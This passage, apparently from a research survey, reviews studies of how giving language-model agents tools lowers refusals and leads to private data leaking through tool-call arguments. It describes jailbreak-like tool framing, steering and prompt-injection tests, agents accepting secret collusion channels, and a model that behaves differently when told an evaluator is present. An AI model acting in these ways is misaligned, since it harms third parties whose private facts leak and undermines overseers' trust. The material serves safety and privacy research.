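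The case for counting attempts still holds. If `send_message` refuses to deliver Dana's diagnosis to an outside address, a log of delivered messages will show no leak, and only the attempts will show what the agent would do with a less restrictive tool.

### Requests that a model has refused in chat

Every run in *Mind the GAP* gave the model tools, and the mismatch was between the model's words and its tool calls within a run. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) incorrectly describes that experiment as posing each request both in plain chat and with tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* does include a chat-only version in its own study, which puts each harmful request in three forms: a plain chat message, an ordinary request to a model with tools, and a tool request under added pressure. This gave 384 matched triples for each of five open-weight models (models whose developers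 publish the trained parameters), across finance, healthcare, education and law.

Their main measure, conditioned divergence, is the share of requests refused in chat for which the matching tool request led to an unsafe call. For tool mode m,

D(m) = (requests refused in chat and followed by an unsafe call in mode m) / (requests refused in chat)

A model cannot lower its D by refusing rarely, because the denominator contains only refused requests. For ordinary tool requests, D was 52% for Qwen3-14B, 29% for Mistral 7B, 23% for Llama 3.1 70B, 13% for Gemma 3 27B and 10% for Command R 7B. Chat refusal rates were a poor guide to D. Qwen and Llama each refused about three-quarters of the harmful chat requests, but Qwen diverged more than twice as often. Added pressure raised D for Qwen and Mistral but raised it little or not at all for the others, so most of the divergence was present without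 it.

Gupta and colleagues scored something closer to disclosure than *Mind the GAP* did. They wrote 20 rules that inspect the arguments of each call. Some fire when an argument contains personal data or when a call to a sending tool includes an unapproved outside recipient. Others fire when the model sets a field that requests protected records or uses a word such as "bypass". The headline rates combine all 20 rules.

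Some of the unsafe calls may not have been decisions to act. In one run under pressure, Gemma declined to retrieve a privileged legal file, offered to demonstrate how it would use the search tool, and stated that it had only simulated the call. However, the log contained a properly formed call requesting privileged material. The study did not execute calls, but a live system would have executed this one.

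*Tool-Framing Bypasses LLM Safety*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, covers more kinds of harm, comparing 1,040 pairs of prompts across 13 categories. One prompt in each pair states a harmful request directly, and the other expresses it as a series of tool operations. With system prompts that cast the model as an agent, refusals fell from 85.2% to 45.0% for GPT-OSS-20b, from 76.9% to 46.3% for DeepSeek-Chat and from 80.7% to 69.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Compliance was especially high for fraud and discrimination, at over 50%, while refusals of hate speech stayed high.

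A natural explanation is that hate speech has to appear in the tool call's argument, since a model can't post a slur with any tool without writing it. Fraud can consist of a transfer, a form and an email that each look ordinary and are fraudulent only in combination. On this account, the model's caution depends much more on the content of the text it is writing than on what a sequence of calls will bring about.

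The contrast may have other explanations. Developers may have trained models more heavily to refuse hate speech, or the rewriting may have removed more evidence of bad intent from the fraud prompts, even though the judge model rated nearly all the pairs as having the same meaning. The tools may also matter. The PyPI package *gpt-oss-redteam*, which has the same name as the package the paper releases, gives the model fake tools with a single text argument described as "put all information here". If the experiment used tools like these, the fraudulent content could also have been visible, and the contrast would depend more on whether the words look harmful by themselves.

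Either way, the result gives little reason to expect that a model will withhold private data. The word "epilepsy" would be as visible in an argument as a slur, but nothing about it looks wrong. Whether it should be there depends on who will read it, which makes Dana's diagnosis more like the fraud cases. A researcher could test the visibility account by having a model send the same abusive text once by typing it into the argument and once by naming a file that contains it.

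### The tool or the wording

Most of these comparisons change more than the presence of a tool. The chat prompts in *Behavior Beyond Text* never mention tools, while the tool prompts name the tools to use, and Gupta and colleagues accept that they cannot separate the effect of the wording from that of the tools. *Tool-Framing* rewrites the request by design. Rewording alone can have an effect. *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety* (Liu, 2026) reports that passing requests through a pipeline of several agents seemed to make almost no difference for GPT, because refusals by the planning agent cancelled the increase in compliance caused by the rewording.

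Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, come closest to isolating the effect of the tool. They object that Yu and colleagues did not test models that could see the tools but were told to answer in words, and they add that condition. They took harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark that pairs such tasks with matching tools, and varied only what surrounded the text of each task. The averages below are unweighted means of their rates for eight open-weight models.

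| Condition | Tools visible | Told to answer in | Average refusal rate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chat | No | Prose | 92% | 73–100% |
| Agent-style system prompt | No | Prose | 94% | 81–99% |
| Tools shown, system prompt neutral about calling | Yes | Prose | 77% | 55–89% |
| Tools shown, system prompt urges calls | Yes | Prose | 69% | 40–85% |
| Tools shown and model told to act | Yes | Tool calls | 53% | 10–79% |

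Telling a model that it was an agent made almost no difference to how often it refused. Showing it the tools lowered refusals in all eight models, even though the instruction was still to answer in prose. Telling it to use the tools lowered refusals further. When the system prompt did not urge calls, making the tools visible accounted for 23% to 62% of each model's total drop in refusals. Instructions to call the tools accounted for the rest.

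The experiment has two weaknesses. The scoring method changes when the tools appear, because a judge model reads the prose in the first two conditions and a program checks for the harmful call in the other three. The refusal rate in plain chat is also inflated. AgentHarm's tasks ask for actions, and a model without tools may decline simply because it can't perform them. Rodríguez and colleagues separate refusals that cite harm from those that cite a missing ability, and they don't count the latter. But they do count refusals that give no reason, which make up most of the Llama models' total. By the same definition, the eight models refused between 23% and 61% of harmless requests in plain chat. Part of the drop in refusals once tools appear may therefore come from models regaining a general willingness to help.

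In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) avoid the change of scoring, because the model writes a final answer both with and without tools, and the same judge scores it. They gave 11 models harmful questions about pictures, such as how to do what a pickpocket in a photograph is doing. The tools could zoom in, label objects, read text in the image and run code on it. None of them could carry out the harm or deliver anything to a third party. With the tools, the rate at which models failed to refuse rose for every model, from 2.3 points for GPT-5.4 to 12.6 for GLM-5V-Turbo. It rose by 4.7 points for Claude Opus 4.7.

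Takehi and colleagues also tested five proprietary models with and without tools, using two styles of system prompt. Tools raised the failure rate by 3.8 points with a short prompt and 4.2 with a longer, structured one, while the style of prompt added at most half a point. The tools' output also seemed not to matter, since a fake zoom that returned the original picture gave almost the same failure rate as a real one (34.2% against 34.0%). Repeating the user's request just before the final answer reduced failures, which suggests that tool use draws the model's attention away from the request.

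So a small part of the effect appears even when the tool is unrelated to the harm, and a model's beliefs about where its tool-call arguments go cannot explain that part. The drops are much larger when the tool can carry out the request and someone has told the model to use it.

### What the model registers

A model might make more unsafe calls with tools because it no longer recognizes the request as harmful, or because it recognizes the harm and acts anyway. Gupta et al. and Rodríguez et al. both tried to find out which by examining the models' internal activations, the numbers a network computes while producing its output.

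Gupta and colleagues took the average activation on harmful chat prompts, subtracted the average on benign ones, and scaled the result to length one. Earlier work had used this method to find a refusal direction, along which requests that a model refuses differ from requests it accepts. Writing μ for an average and x for the activation on a new prompt,

r = (μ_harmful − μ_benign) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_benign‖

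refusal activation = x · r

The refusal activation fell when tools were present in four of the five models, with no clear change in Llama. A low value predicted an unsafe call in all five, with an AUC between 0.76 and 0.86. (The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe run has a lower value than a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing would score 0.5.)

To test whether the refusal activation affects unsafe calls or only predicts them, the researchers used activation patching. In each tool run, they replaced the activation with its value from the matching chat run, then counted how many unsafe calls went away.

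| Model | Unsafe calls that went away | Model made a safe call instead | Model made no call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 24% | 9% | 15% |
| Mistral 7B | 20% | 6% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 34% | 6% | 29% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 90% | 3% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13% | 3% | 9% |

Where the intervention worked, it mostly stopped the model from calling a tool. Of the calls the patched models still made, 80% to 96% were unsafe. The safety-reinforced prompt in *Mind the GAP* also reduced unsafe calls mainly by reducing calls overall. If Dana's assistant stopped using `send_message`, it would keep her diagnosis private but would never tell Tom her dates.

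The direction may also be misnamed in some models. Removing it made Command R, Mistral and Llama refuse fewer harmful chat requests, as expected, but it made Qwen and Gemma refuse more, so it is less clear what Gemma's 90% means.

Rodríguez and colleagues built a direction the same way but call it a harm direction. A direction fitted on chat prompts still distinguished harmful from benign tool prompts fairly well (AUC 0.76 to 0.91), so the information about harm is still present when tools are available. At the same score along this direction, models refused more often in chat than with tools, especially when the score indicated only mild harm. This evidence suggests that tools raise the level of apparent harm at which a model refuses.

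The two papers are harder to reconcile on whether tools weaken the signal. Rodríguez and colleagues found that tools moved activations along the harm direction, but no more than along random directions. The drop that Gupta and colleagues measured could therefore be part of a general change that tools make to the whole representation. The results do not conflict directly, because Gupta and colleagues saw no clear drop in Llama 3.1 70B, the only model in both studies.

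### Sending private information

Nearly all the evidence so far concerns either requests that are harmful whoever receives the result or restricted data that the model reads. In an appendix, Rodríguez and colleagues repeat their comparison using private messages, with 250 scenarios adapted from PrivacyLens, a collection of privacy test cases. In each scenario, a user asks the model to send someone private information about a third person through a named communication tool. Every run uses the same system prompt, which forbids disclosing such information to unauthorized recipients. The model must answer in prose in one condition and use the tool in the other.

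| Model | Refused in prose | Refused with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 86.4% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.0% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96.4% | 22.0% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 67.6% | 22.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 81.6% | 70.8% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 56.4% | 48.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 34.0% | 29.6% |

The content, recipient and policy are the same in both columns, but only the tool call in the second column can send the information to the recipient. A prose answer reaches only the user. If refusals depended on the consequences, models would refuse more often in the second column. All eight refused less often, although the difference for gpt-oss-20b could be due to chance. The models' activations separated private requests from harmless ones almost perfectly in both conditions, so failures to detect private information probably don't explain the failures to refuse.

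This version has only two conditions, so it cannot separate the effect of seeing the tool from the effect of being told to use it. The prose figures may also make the models look better than they are, because refusing to send a message is easy when there is no way to send it. But the low figures in the second column don't depend on that comparison. Three of the eight models had an explicit rule against the disclosure and made it anyway almost every time.

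The user in these scenarios explicitly asks for the disclosure, so an assistant that complies fails differently from one that volunteers Dana's diagnosis while arranging a hotel. Every private request also names an unauthorized recipient, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models would have behaved differently if the recipient had been entitled to the information.

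## Experiments that change only how a tool is described

Adding a tool changes both what a model can do and what it reads, and either change could explain a drop in refusals. Researchers can separate the two by rewriting the tool's specification without changing what the tool does. For example, Dana's `web_search` would still send queries to the same company if its specification were in plain English instead of JSON, or if its name were a nonsense word.

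A change of format is an especially clean test because JSON brackets carry no information about who receives a query. Renaming `save_note` to `post_update`, by contrast, might reasonably lead a model to infer a new destination.

### JSON and plain text

In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) took 400 harmful requests from ToolSafety, a collection of tool-use scenarios, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite each one as a harmless request that fitted the same scenario and tools. They checked the rewrites by hand. Llama 3.1 8B refused 58% of the harmful requests in plain chat, but 3% when they came in an agent's prompt, which added a description of the agent's role, instructions for using tools, and the tool specifications.

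To find out which addition mattered most, they examined the model's activations. They used the same method as Gupta and colleagues to compute a refusal direction from 280 of the pairs in plain chat, then scored the other 120 pairs with it. They summarised the scores with the AUROC, or AUC. A higher AUC means the direction separates harmful requests from harmless ones more clearly, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

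| Prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chat | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Role description added | 0.933 | 0.894 | 0.916 |
| Tool-use instructions also added | 0.891 | 0.863 | 0.885 |
| Tool specifications also added | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| Plain chat, padded to the full length | 0.916 | 0.867 | 0.904 |

The tool specifications caused the largest fall in all three models. Pan and colleagues report an average fall of 0.136, but they measured it against plain chat, so it includes the effect of the instructions. The specifications alone account for about 0.10 and the instructions for about 0.035. Prompt length explains little of the fall in Llama and Mistral, but in Qwen, padding the chat prompt produced almost a third of it.

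They then changed the format and the meaning of the specifications separately. In the plain-text version they removed the JSON syntax, the nesting, the argument types and the markers for required fields, but kept the tool's name, its purpose and the meaning of its arguments. Dana's search tool would become:

```
web_search(query)
- Search the web and return the top results.
- query: What to look for
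```

In the nonsense version they kept the JSON and replaced the words in names and descriptions with pronounceable made-up words of about the same length. An invented equivalent for Dana's tool would be:

```json
{
  "name": "blon_tavrik",
  "description": "Drusk the fep and sorvet the gan trelms.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "morvy": { "type": "string", "description": "Plam to drev sot" }
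    },
    "required": ["morvy"]
  }
}
```

| Tool specifications | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original JSON | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| Plain text, same meaning | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
| JSON, nonsense words | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |

Plain text reversed nearly all of the fall the specifications had caused in Llama, all of it in Mistral and about three-quarters of it in Qwen. Nonsense words made little difference. Pan and colleagues conclude that the format caused most of the fall. They suggest that training models to use tools pairs JSON specifications with acting so often that the format becomes a cue to act, but they did not test this explanation.

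The AUROC figures probably overstate the damage, at least for Llama, because they all rely on a direction fitted to plain chat, and a plain-text specification looks more like chat than JSON does. When Pan and colleagues fitted a new direction to Llama's agent prompts, the AUROC on those prompts rose from 0.740 to 0.834, which removed about half of the fall from 0.927. Rodríguez and colleagues found a similar pattern in the same model. Their chat direction scored 0.947 on chat prompts and 0.809 on tool prompts, but a direction fitted to tool prompts scored 0.892 on them. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.22, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular.

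The researchers have good reason to keep one direction throughout, because refitting it for each format could hide the shift they want to measure. But this leaves open how much of the gain from plain text comes from a stronger refusal signal and how much from a better match between the prompt and the direction used to measure that signal.

Pan and colleagues did not report how often the agent refused when its own prompt contained plain-text specifications, so it is unclear how much of the drop from 58% to 3% comes from the format. They also removed several features of JSON at once, and any of them could be responsible.

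### The Schema Direction

Pan and colleagues next measured how the format moves the model's activations. They gave Llama each harmful request with both versions of the specifications and averaged the difference, which they call the Schema Direction:

R = average of (h_JSON − h_text)

Here h is the activation once the model has read the whole prompt.

This direction pointed away from refusal at every layer for harmful requests, but for harmless requests it pointed away in the early layers and towards refusal in the later ones. JSON therefore brought the two kinds of request closer together, and they were still closer together when the model produced the first piece of its answer.

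They tested whether this shift affects behaviour by leaving the prompt in JSON and subtracting a multiple of the Schema Direction from one layer's activations while the model wrote. The table gives the results on harmful requests.

| Strength of the intervention | Refused | Made a harmful call | Malformed output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 95% | 0% |
| 4 | 47.5% | 45% | 7.5% |
| 8 | 20% | 2.5% | 77.5% |
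| 12 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

At a strength of 4, refusals rose by more than 40 points and most outputs were still usable. Harmful calls fell further at higher strengths, but this is not a safety gain, because by then the model could barely write a valid call.

The intervention shows that subtracting the Schema Direction from activations can restore refusals, but it is weaker evidence that the format works through a mechanism separate from the refusal direction. The two directions are partly opposed, so subtracting the Schema Direction also moves activations along the refusal direction, which was already known to make models refuse. A better test would remove the part of the Schema Direction that lies along the refusal direction before steering with the rest. The experiment also didn't include harmless requests, which the steered model might have refused too.

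It may not generalise beyond Llama 3.1 8B either. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), which tested whether models call a relevant retrieval tool for a harmful purpose, found that the link between refusing in text and declining to call the tool was partial and differed between models. Gupta and colleagues restored a refusal signal by another method, but this reversed only a minority of unsafe calls in four of their five models.

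Rodríguez and colleagues found a higher refusal threshold with tools, which is a different explanation. Both explanations could be true, since their study compared tool prompts with chat and never varied the format of the specifications. Comparing requests that have the same refusal score in JSON and in plain text would separate the two. The model should refuse those requests equally often in both formats if JSON only weakens the signal, and less often in JSON if it raises the threshold.

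### A safety check in plain text

The same researchers used these results to build a safeguard called SafeKeep. Before the agent acts, the same model is given the request and plain-text tool specifications and asked whether carrying out the request would be unsafe. If it answers no, the request goes to the ordinary agent, which still uses JSON. If it answers yes, SafeKeep blocks the tools and starts a refusal for the model to complete.

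A separate safety check might help whatever the format, so Pan and colleagues also tested SafeJudge, a version that keeps the specifications in JSON during the check. Comparing the two versions gives their best evidence on format, because it measures refusals directly and little else differs. They used 176 harmful tasks from AgentHarm and 176 matching harmless ones. The figures for harmless tasks below are calculated from the paper's overall accuracy scores, which weight the two sets equally.

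| Model | Harmful tasks refused: no check | JSON check | Plain-text check | Harmless tasks handled correctly: no check | JSON check | Plain-text check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.0% | 6.2% | 72.2% | 99% | 100% | 86% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.3% | 36.9% | 73.3% | 98% | 97% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 40.3% | 70.5% | 79.5% | 100% | 86% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.6% | 66.4% | 57.4% | 94% | 57% | 87% |
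| *Average* | 23.8% | 45.0% | 70.6% | 98% | 85% | 89% |

Switching the check to plain text raised refusals of harmful tasks by 66 and 36 points for the two small open-weight models and by 9 points for Gemini, but lowered them by 9 points for GPT-5.4 mini. However, the JSON check also made GPT-5.4 mini fail on many harmless tasks, and plain text helped it tell harmful tasks from harmless ones, even though it refused fewer of the harmful ones. So the format mattered for all four models, though much more for the weakest. SafeKeep also lowered the average share of harmless tasks handled correctly from 98% to 89%.

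Pan and colleagues also tested SafeKeep against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent retrieves. Across the four models, these attacks succeeded on average 25.6% of the time with no check, about 21% with the JSON check and 2.5% with the plain-text one. GPT-5.4 mini resisted every attack even without a check. But the format can make a big difference to a proprietary model too. Gemini's failure rate on the simpler attacks fell from 56.4% with no check to 32.8% with the JSON check and 0.4% with the plain-text one.

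SafeKeep would do little for Dana. Its check assesses the user's request before the agent writes the search query. Her request for a hotel is harmless, so it would pass, and the ordinary agent could still include her diagnosis in the query.

### Changing what the description means

FACADE is a 2026 benchmark that measures whether agents gather the information they need to justify an action. In it, Forshaw changed one tool's name and description and turned agents from fully exploitable to fully compliant. The size of the effect varied across models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

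This need not contradict the small effect of nonsense words, because the experiments changed different things. Pan and colleagues removed meaning, while Forshaw replaced one meaningful description with another. Renaming `send_message` to `blon_tavrik` would give Dana's assistant no new reason to check a message with her, but a description that said "sends at once and cannot be recalled" would. The experiments also measured different outcomes. One measured how well activations separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and the other measured whether agents took the steps a task required. A description could easily affect whether agents take those steps without affecting how well activations separate the requests.

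In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) varied the wording more systematically. In one experiment, four agents play Liar's Bar, a card game in which players bluff about their hands. One agent is offered a private channel to another player of its choice, which opens only if that player also agrees. The channel works the same way however it is described. The table shows how often three of the twelve models accepted the offer.

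| Wording of the offer | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret and unfair to other players | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| As above, but not attributed to the game's designer | 0% | 0% | 52% |
| As above, but from the designer and not called unfair | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Private and exclusive, in neutral terms | 100% | 58% | 100% |
| With ethical concerns raised | 0% | 0% | 0% |
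| With ethical concerns and possible penalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Claude and Qwen were the only models to refuse the first offer, but both accepted the neutrally worded one at least half of the time. They accepted similarly worded legitimate analysis and guidance tools only 0% to 37% of the time, so neutral wording alone was not enough to make them accept a tool.

Newer models behaved in much the same way. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 accepted the channel in every trial when it was described neutrally, but in only 6%, 10% and 0% of trials, respectively, when it was explicitly described as unfair. Claude Opus 5 accepted the channel every time under both descriptions. However, it always refused another tool, a secret strategic hint, when the offer described it as unfair, and always accepted it when the wording was neutral. Sonnet 5 refused even the neutral offers when the prompt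 mentioned an outside evaluator, including when the prompt stated that the evaluator could not see its decision.

Part of this could be good sense, since an agent told that a tool is unfair has a reason to decline it, and the neutral offer omits that reason. But the neutral offer did describe the channel as private and exclusive, and the agent knew the rules of a competitive game, so it could have worked out the unfairness itself. Claude refused with or without the word "unfair" as long as the rest of the adversarial wording stayed. It seems to have responded more to the accumulated warning signs in the text than to what the channel would do.

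The experiment measured whether agents accept a channel, which happens before they send anything through it. When smaller open-weight models played with the channel open, about 80% of their messages revealed the sender's cards. Zeng and Rudzicz did not compare what agents sent under different descriptions of the channel.

### Choosing a tool and using it

Descriptions also affect which tool an agent picks. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (Faghih, 2025) edited the descriptions of tools that competed with alternatives, and some edits made GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B use a tool more than ten times as often. According to an earlier version, *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (2025), assertive wording was the most effective single edit, though a combination of edits worked better.

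These experiments did not track private data, but when tools belong to different companies, the agent's choice of tool determines which company receives the data. If two search companies each offered Dana's assistant a tool, the one with the more assertive description could receive most of her queries. The assistant might write the same query either way, so a test that checked only the contents of the arguments would miss the effect.

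The way developers divide an agent's abilities into tools can matter too. Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Is in the Interface*, gave three models six sets of tools for fixing software bugs. All six offered roughly the same capabilities, and over 11,700 runs each model solved a similar share of the problems whichever set it had. Other aspects of its behaviour changed:

- Separate tools for common operations, such as viewing and editing files, made success more consistent than a general command line did. The share of problems that Qwen3-Coder-30B solved in all of nine attempts rose from 2.0% to 9.4%.
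- A search tool that took ordinary English led agents to open over 11% more of the relevant files, although it ran on the same basic commands.
- Agents that wrote Python code in place of separate tool calls needed 41.6% fewer steps for similar results.

Xu and colleagues also added a scratchpad, a tool that accepted any text and only confirmed receipt. It had little effect on behaviour. They measured performance, not safety. But an agent that opens more files has more private material in its context, so the English-language search tool could put more of that material at risk even if the agent were no more willing to disclose it.

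Schemas can also mislead people who use them to check an agent's behaviour. *HALLPERM* (Alam, Ahad and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models assume permissions that a tool's interface does not document, using 16 models, six tools and 768 cases. Models used undocumented parameters in 0.78% of cases, but their written reasoning expressed unsafe intent in 66%. For tools that ran code or queried a database, models never used undocumented parameters, but their reasoning expressed unsafe intent in more than 80% of cases.

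An agent using a tool that runs code has little need for undocumented parameters, since the tool's ordinary input already allows a great deal. A call can match the schema and still do harm. A stricter system prompt reduced undocumented parameters from 0.93% to 0.60% but did not reduce unsafe intent (64.6% before, 67.3% after). Unsafe reasoning may not lead to an unsafe call, so the unsafe-intent percentages are not rates of harmful transmissions.

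### Leaks without obvious wording

An agent may disclose a private fact that none of its tools returned. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an employee who asks an assistant to process an expense report. The assistant finds a restaurant charge, a matching lunch in the calendar, a contact card for a recruiter, and a search about non-compete clauses. From these it infers that the employee may be looking for another job, and it includes this in a report to the employee's manager.

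On 1,000 artificial tasks of this kind, six models completed 98.0% and disclosed the unnecessary conclusion in 88.6%. Leakage rose with the number of tool results the agent had to combine, from 78.7% for two results to 93.4% for five.

Qiao and colleagues report that leakage persisted in tasks with fewer "surface cues", meaning words from the sensitive conclusion. They did not vary the tool descriptions. They sorted the tasks by how many of these words appeared, and leakage was 82.3% in the third with the fewest. The overall average implies about 92% in the other two-thirds. So obvious wording goes with somewhat more leakage, but most of the leakage doesn't depend on it. This comparison is less controlled than a rewording experiment, because the tasks in the lowest third may differ from the others in more than vocabulary.

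Removing irrelevant tools or having the model choose its tools one at a time barely changed leakage. With Qwen3-32B and GPT-5.4, leakage was 85.9% in the standard set-up and 85.5% with either change. Instructions to consider the recipient and purpose lowered leakage from 89.4% to 88.0% in models without step-by-step reasoning, and from 81.4% to 71.4% with reasoning enabled. All these figures cover leaks in the agents' final answers but not in their tool-call arguments.

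### The same sentence through different tools

The most direct test for Dana's case would have an agent handle the same private sentence with tools that differ only in their stated purpose, such as searching, messaging or saving a note. Three searches of the paper repository arXiv found no such experiment. One was for this exact design, and two were for studies of renamed or re-described tools. None covered the wider web, so a study may exist elsewhere.

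*The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) comes close to varying only the description. It uses a policy that specifies which facts about a user may go to which tool and for what purpose. For example, the policy might allow a user's occupation to go to a tool that routes support requests but not to a marketing service. An agent should treat those two tools differently, because their recipients and real purposes differ as well as their descriptions.

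The missing experiment would keep the recipient and the real purpose fixed, as in the label-by-sink test. Dana's assistant might have three tools called `search_notes`, `message_self` and `save_memory`, each with one identical text field. The context would state that all three write to a notebook that only Dana can read and that she uses to plan her trip. An agent that decides by destination would be equally willing to write "epilepsy" through any of them. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that every agent would pass. It reports that small models trained to ask for confirmation before risky actions tied the habit to the tools' names when their training did not include labels for the tools' effects.

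## Private data in the arguments of everyday tools

Agents also disclose private data when nobody has made a harmful request or disguised a tool. For example, an agent asked to book an appointment or get a refund may complete the task but also send a tool private facts that the tool does not need. To measure this, researchers must decide which facts each tool needs, and they have done so in different ways.

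### Which facts each tool may receive

*ToolPrivacyBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents on 2,150 business tasks, such as registering a patient or filing a tax return. It includes 1,150 new tasks and adapts the rest from existing tool-use benchmarks. The tools connected to mock systems that logged every argument they received, which showed what an agent had sent even when its final answer contained no private data.

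For each task, Hu and colleagues listed the private facts and decided which tools needed which facts. This gives a matrix A with a row for each fact and a column for each tool, where an entry is 1 if the tool may receive the fact and 0 if it may not. Their example comes from healthcare, and a tick stands for 1:

| Fact | Registration | Payment | Prescription | Notification | Handoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
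| Name | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Phone | ✓ | | | ✓ | |
| Symptom | ✓ | | ✓ | | |
| Insurance type | | ✓ | | | |
| Last digits of card | | ✓ | | | |
| Medication pickup ID | | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Workflow status | | | | ✓ | ✓ |

The matrix is a simplified version of contextual integrity, in which a symptom is appropriate in a registration but not in a payment. The agents never saw the matrix, which Hu and colleagues used only to score them afterwards.

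Let D(p, k) be 1 if fact p appears in the arguments of call k, in its original words or reworded, and 0 otherwise. Let A(p, k) be the matrix entry for fact p and the tool used in call k. The over-disclosure rate, which the paper abbreviates to FOR, is

FOR = Σ D(p, k) × [A(p, k) = 0] / Σ [A(p, k) = 0]

Both sums run over every call and every fact, and the square bracket equals 1 when the condition inside it holds. The denominator is the number of chances the agent had to send a fact to the wrong tool, so a task does not score worse just because it is long.

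The healthcare table has 20 empty cells. Suppose an agent calls each tool once and makes no mistakes until the handoff, where it writes a summary containing the patient's name, phone number, symptom, insurance type and card digits. It has over-disclosed 5 times out of a possible 20, so its FOR is 25%. The per-tool rate counts over-disclosures and chances for one tool at a time, so it is 100% for the handoff and 0% for each of the others. ToolFOR is the average of these rates, 20%. FreeTextFOR counts only over-disclosed facts that appear in free-text fields such as notes and messages. All five did here, so it is also 25%.

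GPT-5.5 did something very similar in one of the healthcare tasks. It mostly kept to the matrix while verifying the patient's identity and recording the visit, but then wrote all five of those facts, and the hospital department, into an administrative summary and the handoff to another team.

### Tickets, handoffs and notes

On the tasks that Hu and colleagues wrote themselves, the agents scored between 92 and 98 out of 100 for completing the work. Their FOR ranged from 16.5% for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 28.6% for GLM 5.1, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both at about 18.5%. On the adapted tasks, it ranged from 10% to 19%.

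Over-disclosure was most common in the tools that staff use to tell each other about a case. The rate was 51.4% for tickets and 34.8% for handoffs. Comments and shared notes also had much higher rates than the backend records where the facts were first entered. When an agent went from creating a record to opening a ticket, it introduced or passed on a forbidden fact 97% of the time. When it went from producing a document to notifying someone about it, it did so 82% of the time.

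Most of these tools have a field for ordinary prose. Over 80% of the `message`, `description` and `work_notes` fields that agents filled in contained at least one forbidden fact. Free text is harder to compare with structured fields overall, because the reported rates don't match the published formulas. Under those formulas, the free-text rate can't be higher than FOR, since it counts a subset of the same leaks and divides by the same total. But the reported free-text rate is higher for every agent, at 29.7% against 18.4% for GPT-5.5. Perhaps Hu and colleagues divided by only the chances to leak that arose in calls with a free-text field. This should affect the figures for tickets less, because a ticket nearly always has a description. The free-text rate for tickets was 50.8%, against 51.4% for all fields, so almost everything that leaked into tickets went through free text.

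Government identifiers reached a forbidden tool in only 3.5% of the possible cases, and facts in the category "secret" in 8.7%, compared with 32% for medical facts and 55% for transaction details. Agents may hold back facts that look secret in themselves, such as a national ID number, but pass on facts whose sensitivity depends on who reads them, which would be bad for Dana. But facts labelled "security-sensitive" leaked 41% of the time, and in one task GPT-5.5 dealt with an exposed access key and then wrote the key into its handoff to the engineers. The rates are also hard to compare because different types of fact came up in different tasks with different tools.

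All of these rates depend on a strict norm. In the healthcare table, the team that takes over the case may learn the medication pickup ID but not the patient's name, which a real clinic might well want. Two annotators who relabelled a tenth of the tasks agreed on 93% of fact-and-tool pairs, but they used the same guideline, which favours withholding in doubtful cases. The guideline also limits general tickets and handoffs to matters such as status, priority and next steps, so some of the gap between these tools and the others may come from that limit. *AgentRaft* (2026) uses a narrower definition, under which data is over-exposed only if the user didn't mean to share it and the task doesn't need it.

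### When the tool needs only a city

Li and Xu (2026), in *ToolMinimize*, tested simpler requests, such as checking the weather near a doctor's office or emailing a manager to ask for a day off. They gave three models 20 of these requests, once with an ordinary system prompt and once with instructions and concrete examples for minimising private data. They then marked the items in each tool call that the tool did not need.

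| Model | Calls with unnecessary data, ordinary prompt | With privacy instructions | Unnecessary items sent, ordinary prompt | With privacy instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 36.0% | 40.9% | 15.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.5% | 50.0% | 34.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0% | 76.2% | 38.9% | 33.3% |

All three models date from 2024, so the exact rates may not hold for current ones. The last two columns show the share of unnecessary items that the models passed on from the requests. Most calls contained something unnecessary, but the models still left out about 60% of the unnecessary items.

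Some of the failures are hard to excuse. Asked to request a day off, all three models told the manager about the user's "severe anxiety and panic attacks". All three also put the words "Couples Counseling" and the counsellor's name in the title of a calendar event, where "Appointment" would have been enough. Other cases are less clear. Li and Xu list five requests for which privacy instructions never helped, including looking up a clinic for sexually transmitted infections and getting directions from home to a rehabilitation centre. An agent can hardly make those calls without revealing something sensitive, because the sensitive thing is what the user wants to find. (Search queries raise this problem constantly, and the next section takes it up.)

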